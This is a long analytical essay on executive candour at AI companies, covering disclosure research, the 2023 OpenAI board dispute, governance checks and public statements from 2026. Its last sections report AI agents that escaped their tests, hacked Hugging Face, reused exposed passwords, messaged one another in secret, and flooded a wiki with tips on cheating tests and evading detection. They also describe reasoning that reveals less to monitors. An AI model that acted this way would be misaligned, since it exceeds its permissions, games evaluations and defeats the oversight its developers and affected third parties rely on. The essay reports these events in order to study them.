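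The chief executive of an AI company could easily copy this by telling staff what the board disliked about the last release, and that might well encourage a junior researcher to mention a worrying test result. But psychological safety is a feeling that people report in surveys, and a team can feel safe without raising more problems. It is also less dangerous to admit criticism of one's management style than to admit that a safeguard is failing, because a regulator or a rival could be interested in the safeguard. Staff also judge leaders by more than what they say about themselves. An OpenAI researcher who has watched the company dismiss three safety researchers will probably give that more weight than a frank talk from the chief executive.

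### Admitting a conflict of interest

Executives who talk about AI risk usually own shares in their own companies. They could disclose this and let listeners make allowances, but *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found two problems with this kind of disclosure.

In one experiment, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it better. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Some of the guessers whose advisers had a reason to exaggerate were told about the conflict of interest. Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

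An example with invented numbers shows how this can leave the listener worse off. Suppose an honest adviser would value the coins at $10. An adviser with an undisclosed interest says $12, and the listener believes it. After disclosing the interest, the adviser says $15, and the listener takes off $1 and guesses $14. That guess is $4 above the honest adviser's valuation, compared with $2 before disclosure, even though the listener now knows about the conflict.

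Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerate more, and explore them further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). One is strategic, since advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice can compensate in advance. The other is moral, since advisers who have given fair warning may feel entitled to exaggerate.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results, and that feedback, penalties and professional norms may prevent some of the harm. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. An AI executive may sincerely believe a biased judgement, in which case listeners have no lie to detect.

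Real listeners, unlike the regulator in Crawford and Sobel's model, seem to correct too little for a bias even when they know about it. A legislature should therefore not treat a declaration of interests as a substitute for a second opinion. The moral explanation also somewhat supports the complaint that executives use their admissions to excuse themselves. But Cain and colleagues studied people who admitted an interest and then gave advice. They did not test whether admitting a danger makes anyone behave more dangerously, or whether admitting a fault leads to worse advice.

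### Messages about AI and the companies that build it

There seems to be no randomised experiment in which some people hear an AI executive admit a fault or warn of catastrophe while others do not. The research firm Engagious ran the nearest test, using focus groups in July and August 2026. It played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions on dials as they listened (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

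The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most people had not heard of the incident. The story had what Engagious calls a sizeable persuasive effect, and people stopped dismissing future dangers as scaremongering.

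This suggests that an executive would persuade more people by describing an actual failure than by repeating a general warning, which fits the theory that listeners discount claims they can't check. But different people heard the two scripts, and Engagious, which was looking for a way to win support for regulation, also changed other parts of the message. The summary omits the number of participants and the size of the effect.

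Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who also wanted to mobilise the public, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. Many people may just ignore talk of extinction, so the fear that it will cause panic looks exaggerated. Whether a persuasive warning has "backfired" also depends on who is judging it. Axios, in *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), counts it as a risk for the companies that their warnings might lead voters to demand regulation.

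Selective disclosure can benefit a company. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's environmental effects. The positive messages made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies.

Partial openness can also earn trust. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, asked 600 people in Singapore to grade short descriptions of imaginary AI companies. A company that gave full explanations of its technology scored 1.82 points higher than one that gave none, while "selective explanations" added 0.87 and better performance in complex settings added only 0.14. A company could therefore get almost half the benefit while choosing what to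 leave out. But participants read only that the explanations existed, not the explanations themselves, and none of the descriptions included an admission of weakness.

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) measured people's choices, which are better evidence than opinions of whether frankness drives customers away. Participants could do a task themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Showing each system's accuracy did not change how often people delegated overall, but it helped them avoid the poor systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of those systems. So if every company has to disclose accuracy, customers may move from bad products to good ones without abandoning AI. That would reassure developers with good systems and give those with poor ones a strong reason to resist such a rule.

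People still delegated too little when they had more information. Erlei and colleagues also ran a version in which most systems were poor and participants could see both the systems' accuracy and the quality of their training data. Participants avoided the bad systems, but delegated only about 58% of the tasks to systems that were right 90% of the time. They lost about 20% compared with delegating everything.

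An admission can still reduce trust in the speaker. Eller College of Management's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire* reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. In every experiment, trust fell when someone disclosed having used AI. The experiments did not test disclosures by AI companies, but the result is awkward for a developer that discloses that its models do much of its safety research, as Anthropic did in its prospectus.

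### From news readers to a legislature

A chief executive testifying to a legislature differs from the sources in these experiments in several ways, including how much the audience trusts them. The BBC's readers rated the government's statisticians an average of 5.3 out of 7 for trustworthiness, and the statisticians had no financial stake in the unemployment rate. A senator who suspects an executive of wanting weak rules, or of exaggerating the product's power, may see any range the executive gives as self-serving. A range probably still works better than a vague caveat, because it did so on both routine and contested topics. The finding that a range barely reduces trust in the source is much less certain to apply to executives.

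The type of uncertainty also differs. A government can improve an unemployment estimate by surveying more people, but nobody can sample future AI catastrophes. If an executive tells senators that the chance of disaster is between 5% and 30%, the range looks like a statistical margin of error but expresses personal judgement, and another expert may reject both ends of it. The executive would then be admitting that experts disagree, as well as that the number is uncertain. Saying who holds which view and why would be franker, though the experiments suggest that this will make some listeners less likely to believe the main claim.

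Unlike the participants, legislators can question the executive, call the company's head of safety, ask an independent expert how much to discount the testimony, and punish a witness who lies. These powers should reduce the harm that Cain and colleagues found, but only if legislators use them. Results from office teams hardly apply to a hearing, because senators don't need the chief executive's encouragement to criticise the company.

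Most importantly, the experiments on uncertainty compare readers who saw a caveat with readers who never learned that the researchers had left one out. An executive whose staff talk to reporters and whose emails may end up in court can't count on doubts staying hidden. A more realistic experiment would add a group that first hears a confident statement from the company and later learns of its private doubts from someone else.

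## The OpenAI board dispute and how directors get information

Directors are more likely than most people to find out what a chief executive hasn't told them, because they can talk to the executive's colleagues. OpenAI's directors did this before they fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Several of the people involved later testified under oath, so the public knows more about what these directors were told, and how they learned the rest, than it does for any other AI company.

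### Five days in November

Fan and Nguyen's law review article on the episode lists the six members of OpenAI's board at the time: Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On 17 November the board announced that Altman was leaving because he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which it said had hindered its ability to do its job (Fortune, 2023).

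The directors gave no examples, even to Altman. He later testified that they told him only that he had not been consistently candid and would not discuss why, according to Lopatto (2026). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She testified that she had feared the company would fall apart (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. On 21 November the company agreed to take Altman back. His conditions for returning included the old board's departure, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), and of the three outside directors only D'Angelo stayed.

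The directors' complaints about Altman covered both silence and falsehood.

### Safety approvals

In 2023, new models were supposed to be reviewed before release by a Deployment Safety Board. This panel was run by OpenAI and Microsoft and was separate from the board of directors. Murati made the most specific allegation about it in a sworn deposition, which lawyers played to the jury in May 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the panel. She had checked this with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no".

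Altman made this statement to a colleague, not to the directors, so it is only indirect evidence about his candour with them. It is also unclear whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, skipped the review. Sutskever used the episode against Altman in 2023, but when OpenAI's lawyer asked him two years later whether the panel had reviewed the model, he said he didn't know. Musk's lawyer nevertheless asked an expert witness, the former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, to assume that Altman had released it without a review. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The Mendocino Voice reports that Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour. His answer is a reasonable account of a board's duties, but it is not evidence of what Altman did because he was told to assume there had been no review.

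Two other allegations concern what the directors were told. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Altman had told them the panel had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. The newspaper also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. An employee stopped one of the directors to tell them about the test after a long board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the deployment in India as one of the red flags that led to the firing. Toner said in a podcast interview in May 2024, not under oath, that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

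Altman has mostly answered such allegations in general terms. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that he testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and expressed regret for "the misunderstandings". A misunderstanding could explain one wrong statement about an approval, but it is a less convincing explanation for several, if the reports are right.

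### ChatGPT and the startup fund

Toner testified that the directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said in a deposition quoted by the legal newspaper Daily Journal. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her testimony is less persuasive than Toner's.

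Two later directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied to Toner in 2024 that ChatGPT had begun as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. This doesn't contradict her, but it suggests that staff may have expected a minor demonstration and not thought it worth telling the board. The episode is therefore weak evidence of deceit, but it shows that the directors had no reliable way of hearing about a launch.

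OpenAI announced its startup fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, using money from Microsoft and other outsiders, and Altman was its legal owner. In the 2024 podcast, Toner said that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. The company replied that putting the fund in his name had been the quickest way to start it, that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary, and that he had no personal financial interest in the fund. Altman gave up ownership in March 2024. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the directors needed to know what he owned to judge whether he had a conflict of interest.

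Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. At the trial, he confirmed that he held an indirect interest through Y Combinator, a startup investor he used to run, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and had stayed out of decisions where appropriate.

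### Toner's paper

In October 2023, Toner and two colleagues at a Georgetown University research centre published a paper that compared OpenAI's conduct unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman objected and began talking to other directors about removing her. When the directors compared their conversations with him, some concluded that he had misrepresented what they had said to one another. According to press accounts, he had claimed that McCauley wanted Toner to leave, which McCauley denied. Toner made a similar accusation in her 2024 interview. A person familiar with Altman's view told The New Yorker that he had handled the matter clumsily but had not tried to manipulate the board.

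Sutskever's sworn testimony partly supports Altman. Sutskever said he found the paper a strange thing for a director to write, and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He had discussed removing Toner with Altman and supported the idea at least once, so Altman did not invent the opposition to her. The narrower accusation is that Altman told one director something false about another, and it depends on the memories of people who had fallen out.

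### The 52-page memo

In autumn 2023 Sutskever discussed Altman's conduct with the three outside directors, and one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He testified in October 2025 that this had been his view and that he had thought the board should dismiss Altman. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, quotes him as saying that he had considered the dismissal for at least a year. It had not seemed feasible until other directors friendlier to Altman left.

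He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. These precautions suggest that he saw no safe way to bring a complaint about the chief executive to the board. They also meant that Altman couldn't correct any mistakes in the memo.

Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He had written that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, which Murati told him she had heard from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He had also repeated Murati's claim that another company had fired Brockman, without asking Brockman, and he had not asked Kwon what the legal department had actually said about GPT-4 Turbo. He told the lawyers that he had "fully believed" Murati, and that he had since learned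 to treat second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". But he also said that nothing he had learned since then had changed his view.

The directors' decision looks more doubtful because Murati, the main source of their evidence, disagreed with it. She testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", but she called her criticism "completely management related" and wanted him to remain chief executive.

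At the trial, Musk's lawyer listed four people who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Their accounts are not independent, because much of what Sutskever knew came from Murati, and the outside directors relied partly on him. The stronger evidence is what each saw personally, such as Murati's conversation with Altman about the legal department, or Toner finding out about ChatGPT online.

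### A board that would not explain itself

After accusing Altman of withholding information, the directors did not give their reasons to him, the staff or the investors. They may have been protecting Murati and other sources, but their silence left others to explain what had happened. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would go against its mission. Toner replied, roughly, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Her reply was frank but unlikely to persuade people whose jobs and shares were at risk.

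Mowshowitz thinks the directors would have won if they had given their reasons at once instead of refusing to explain. He may be right that refusing was a mistake, but even a well-documented case might not have persuaded employees, who were expecting to sell shares at a high price and had an offer of jobs at Microsoft. The directors did not have such a case. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience.

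In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of their findings. According to the summary, the lawyers found that the old board had acted within its discretion and that its public statement had accurately described its reasons. They also found that it had moved hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in him.

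The lawyers also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety. This finding is compatible with Toner's account, though OpenAI's defenders have cited it against her. A director can object to being misled about a safety approval without thinking the product is dangerous.

The summary omits the most important finding, whether Altman misled the board. The lawyers confirmed that the old directors had stated their reasons accurately, which doesn't establish that the reasons were true. Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. Outsiders can't tell which allegations the lawyers checked or what they concluded about each. The new board had agreed to work with Altman before it commissioned the review, so it had good reason to publish the details if they cleared him.

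### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and later started a competitor, sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose and enriched themselves. Altman's candour was a side issue, but Musk's lawyers spent a lot of time on it to damage his credibility as a witness.

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that this ended the case before the jurors could consider its merits, so the court did not decide whether Altman had been honest with his board.

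The trial produced Altman's fullest answer under oath. He disagreed with the four witnesses and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He said he typically tells the truth but has told the occasional lie. He doubted that lack of candour was the full reason for the firing, and added that the directors "asked me to come back the next morning", according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). That request is weak evidence that the directors had another motive, because by then they were facing the collapse of the company.

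The evidence is fairly strong that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell its directors about important matters when he should have. The evidence on whether he meant to deceive them is weaker. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee who has publicly criticised some of the company's legal tactics, thinks people are too willing to believe extreme things about Altman. But directors need the information whatever the chief executive's intentions, and companies have several ways of getting it to them.

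### Internal audit

By November 2023 the directors had many allegations but had verified few of them. Many companies have an internal audit department to do this kind of checking. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains how internal audit fits into the three lines model, which most listed companies use to manage risk. The first line is the staff who build and sell the product and handle its risks from day to day. The second line is specialists in areas such as risk and compliance, who help those staff but also monitor and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board.

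Auditors check how others manage risks. If the chief risk officer tells the directors that a danger is small, the head of audit tells them whether the method behind that claim can be trusted. Auditors might find, for example, that the company never ran a test its safety policy requires, or that the people who built a model also evaluated it.

An internal auditor at OpenAI would probably have found the missing safety approvals through the routine work of listing every model and feature that reached users and asking to see the approval for each. This would also have uncovered the test in India, as long as the auditor could examine what Microsoft was doing with OpenAI's models. A check of executives' outside interests would have revealed the startup fund.

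Auditing would have been less useful for the ChatGPT launch, because auditors mostly examine past events and the directors needed to know beforehand. A simple rule requiring management to notify the board before every launch would have been enough. Auditors also would not have heard Altman's private conversations about Toner.

Internal audit might have made the biggest difference to the handling of Sutskever's memo. Schuett suggests that whistleblowers could take their concerns to internal audit, which staff may trust more than a department under the chief executive. Sutskever could have handed over his screenshots, and an auditor could have questioned Kwon and Lightcap and asked Altman for his side. The directors would then have known which claims were well supported before they voted, and would have had findings to show the staff afterwards. Schuett, writing before the sworn testimony,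 thought it was difficult to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed at OpenAI.

He also describes the limitations of audits. They slow work down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and an auditor who found a flaw in that work might have added weeks or months. Senior managers can also find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent. If Sutskever was right that Altman could make a board inquiry disappear, an auditor inside the same company would have been vulnerable too.

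The third limitation is that few people understand both auditing and AI. This would hardly have mattered in 2023, because an auditor can notice a missing approval or find out who owns a fund without understanding neural networks. It matters much more when the problem is technical. An auditor without AI expertise could confirm that OpenAI was monitoring its models' written reasoning but not realise that the method was becoming less reliable.

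Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Based on public information, no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit function when Schuett was writing.

### Safety committees

A board can also assign a few directors to oversee safety. OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in 2024, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. The committee can require safeguards or stop a release. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had formally asked for a delay twice. Many other times, it had asked for more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back.

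This power gives management a reason to be forthcoming. The chief executive in Adams and Ferreira's model keeps quiet to avoid interference, but if the company cannot launch until the committee has seen the results, keeping quiet also delays the launch.

Such a committee would probably have discovered in 2022 that two features of GPT-4 lacked approval, because it could have asked the review panel directly for its decisions. It might still have missed ChatGPT, if staff thought a new interface for an existing model didn't need a review. An approval also shows only that a review took place. Lopatto reports Toner's testimony that the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which suggests some early approvals were worth little.

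A committee that concentrates on releases can also miss dangers that arise earlier. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company was still testing them. According to a timeline by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed by May that supposedly isolated AI agents were exchanging messages. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a security evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company halted the tests after a server crashed on 4 July and resumed them three days later. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

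Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about any of the earlier events. Part of the problem was that executives can't tell directors about a danger they haven't recognised, which is not a lack of candour. But staff had seen the warning signs, and a committee could require management to report certain events, such as agents communicating across a barrier meant to separate them, whether or not anyone thinks they are important.

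### Direct access to staff

In 2023 the outside directors learned most of what troubled them from employees, largely by luck. One employee happened to mention the test in India. Sutskever, who sat on the board with Toner and McCauley, testified that he did not interact often with either of them and that he saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met.

Regular private meetings with senior staff would have been better. If the directors had met the company's senior lawyer every few months without Altman, they could have asked whether any model had skipped a safety review. Similar meetings with the head of safety might have revealed the problem with GPT-4's features. Neither person would necessarily have known about the startup fund. Private meetings would also have made it easier for Murati to give the directors her own account, including her view that Altman should stay, which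 wasn't in Sutskever's memo.

In March 2024 OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. It might have helped someone who wanted to report the test in India but didn't know any directors. It would have helped Sutskever less, because he could already reach the board and his difficulty was proving what he said. Anonymous reports are also harder to check, because the directors may not be able to ask the sender for more details.

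These channels depend on staff believing they can use them safely, and OpenAI's dismissals of safety researchers in autumn 2026 may have made that harder to believe.

### The nonprofit after the restructuring

OpenAI's nonprofit is supposed to provide another check on management. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure as a public benefit corporation in return for 20 concessions. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. When those directors make decisions about safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit's board.

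In September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed how well this was working. It welcomed Kolter's testimony but found several weaknesses. Every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. The agreements required OpenAI to appoint, within a year, a second director who served only the nonprofit, but after ten months it had not named one. It had added two people to both boards, both of whom run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. The nonprofit had hired people to give away money, but there was no public sign that it had hired anyone to help oversee the corporation. The safety committee's members work part-time.

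Not For Private Gain opposed much of the restructuring and relied on public information, so it may have missed staff or procedures that OpenAI doesn't advertise. But nobody disputes that the two boards overlap. This helps the nonprofit's directors learn whatever the corporation's directors learn, but it also means that a chief executive who keeps something from one board keeps it from the other. If Altman had not mentioned the startup fund or the test in India to a pair of boards like these, the second board would have been no more likely to find out than the first. A nonprofit with its own investigators and a right to inspect the corporation's records would have had a much better chance.

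In 2023 the nonprofit's directors had complete legal control of OpenAI and used it to fire Altman, but they could not make the decision last, and better information would not have solved that problem. Altman said on a podcast the following year that the board had been legally able to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure. He now sits on the board that decides who runs the company, and when Musk's lawyer asked whether he would ever fire himself, he said he had "no current plans to do so".

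The corporation must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in the first report when and how it had told the safety committee about the incidents before the attack on Hugging Face, and how many staff and how much money the committee has. OpenAI could answer both questions without revealing technical secrets.

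## What AI executives said publicly in 2026 compared with what their companies did

OpenAI's directors could ask Altman's colleagues what he had left out, but most outsiders can only compare what executives say in public with what their companies do next. In 2026 the leaders of several AI companies asked for ways to slow the technology down while their companies kept releasing stronger models.

### Pacing the Frontier

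On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of AI then improving too fast for anyone to understand or control. They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Their one request was for the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that the world would need to control the speed of automated AI research.

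The AI workers did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause, with a neutral party to check that every company was keeping to it, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Without such checks, the companies are in a stag hunt, where each would cooperate if it trusted the others to do the same, but doubts that they will.

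The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders. Pachocki signed for the researchers at OpenAI, chief scientist Shengjia Zhao for those at Meta, and head of AI safety Anca Dragan for those at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz found only one conspicuous absence, SpaceX, which owns xAI.

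Mowshowitz quotes a count in which the signatories make up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and presumably include lawyers and salespeople, so the percentages are a poor guide to what researchers think. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous.

Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, complained that the signatories had softened the message. They wrote of "emerging risks", which could mean the security failures of that summer or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous, but defends it because a blunter statement would have attracted fewer signatures. He is probably right about that, but a legislator reading the statement can't tell which of the two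 dangers Amodei or Zhao had in mind.

The statement did give politicians something to cite. A week later, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, endorsed it in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) and said the country needed mandatory rules for AI, which the signatories had not asked for.

### An Alien Mind

Pachocki went further in *An Alien Mind*, which OpenAI published on 6 September. He wrote that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Scaling means training AI with more and more computing power. He didn't say the current speed was already irresponsible, or when it would become so.

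He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the companies have shared safety standards. He wants governments to turn the companies' own safety policies into binding requirements for further development, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He also promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which leaves OpenAI to decide when that is necessary. The promise is still stronger than anything in "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories stressed how hard it is for one company to slow down alone.

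His warning that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning already applied to GPT-6 Astra, which the company had released three days earlier. OpenAI's own tests had found that Astra's written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

Pachocki's best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them as a defence against other dangerous AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular because it answers powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument makes sense if less careful developers are going to build dangerous systems anyway. But every developer can use it, and each new defensive model gives the others another reason to hurry. Pachocki warned that the need for defence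 must not become an excuse for recklessness.

On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI also reported that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it admitted that it does not yet know how to get all the way to self-improving AI safely. Two days later, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, it revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had proved one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems.

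### Other leaders, and the opposition

Altman has said much the same as Pachocki in milder terms. He wrote in September that AI progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that competitive pressure on America did not justify recklessness. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes both remarks.

Amodei has offered the most detailed plan. In January he published a 20,000-word warning. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought its remedies more valuable than its warnings. In June Amodei wrote another essay, which Anthropic released with a legislative proposal on testing frontier models. That month the company also called for a way to pause AI development worldwide. It rejected pausing alone because that would only change who led, according to Quartz (2026). In a third essay,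 in September, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and that democratic governments coordinate a slowdown and try to bring in authoritarian ones. Umoh points out that his proposed limits depend on the whole industry accepting them.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January that he would prefer a somewhat slower pace, which would require coordination. Mowshowitz does not name him among the prominent signatories of July's statement. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month moratorium and founded xAI the same year.

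Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has opposed a coordinated slowdown, although his chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier". Outsiders seldom see such a disagreement inside a company while it is still going on. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, complained in 2025 that Amodei seemed to think AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it.

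The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected the idea of a pause on 8 September, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Over the summer, however, his government had forced Anthropic to suspend two new models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another. Delaying a release is different from halting development, but officials had shown that they were willing to hold back American companies without waiting for China.

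### What OpenAI disclosed about Hugging Face, and when

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 allows a closer comparison, because OpenAI had to explain its own models' misconduct while outsiders were also investigating it. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible. The next day, as a worried customer, it asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

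On 20 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests. Hugging Face had already gone to the police, so someone else might have traced it anyway, but OpenAI promptly made the very embarrassing news public on 21 July.

OpenAI's first account of the break-in was incomplete. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally", which was true, but did not say that the team had noticed it only about a week after the break-in began. OpenAI also believed that its models had been obsessed with finding the answers to a test. The outside researchers who later reviewed the incident found that the models already had a way to produce the answers and were mostly trying to make the cheating look legitimate. OpenAI had described its findings as preliminary, so this error is easier to excuse than the missing dates.

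*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that executives at other companies soon asked for more details. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted OpenAI to let the industry study the details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). On 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used exposed passwords for four accounts on other services, and for a few more accounts during other tests. On 5 August, its staff told a security conference that the models had been leaving one another messages for months.

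On 26 August OpenAI published a full technical report, with a summary in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company now acknowledged the warning signs that its staff had seen since May but, as Forlini noticed, left out the instructions it had given the models. Researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They reported that OpenAI had set the terms of their review, which covered 26 June to 13 July and allowed them six days on its premises.

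Nine days later the public learned of an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed at all. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters that OpenAI's models had taken over a little-used German wiki for programmers. The models had made more than 15,000 edits, many of them tips on cheating in tests and avoiding detection. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet while executives dealt with Hugging Face. Others said colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false.

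OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the wiki incident, and promised to publish rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It argued that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for what to report. The argument has some merit, because models misbehave in small ways all the time and nobody would read a list of every case, but 15,000 edits to someone else's website is a large case. The site's moderators were also easy to identify, as are the patients to whom English hospitals owe an explanation. OpenAI could have told the moderators privately, and neither Reuters nor Fortune reports that it did.

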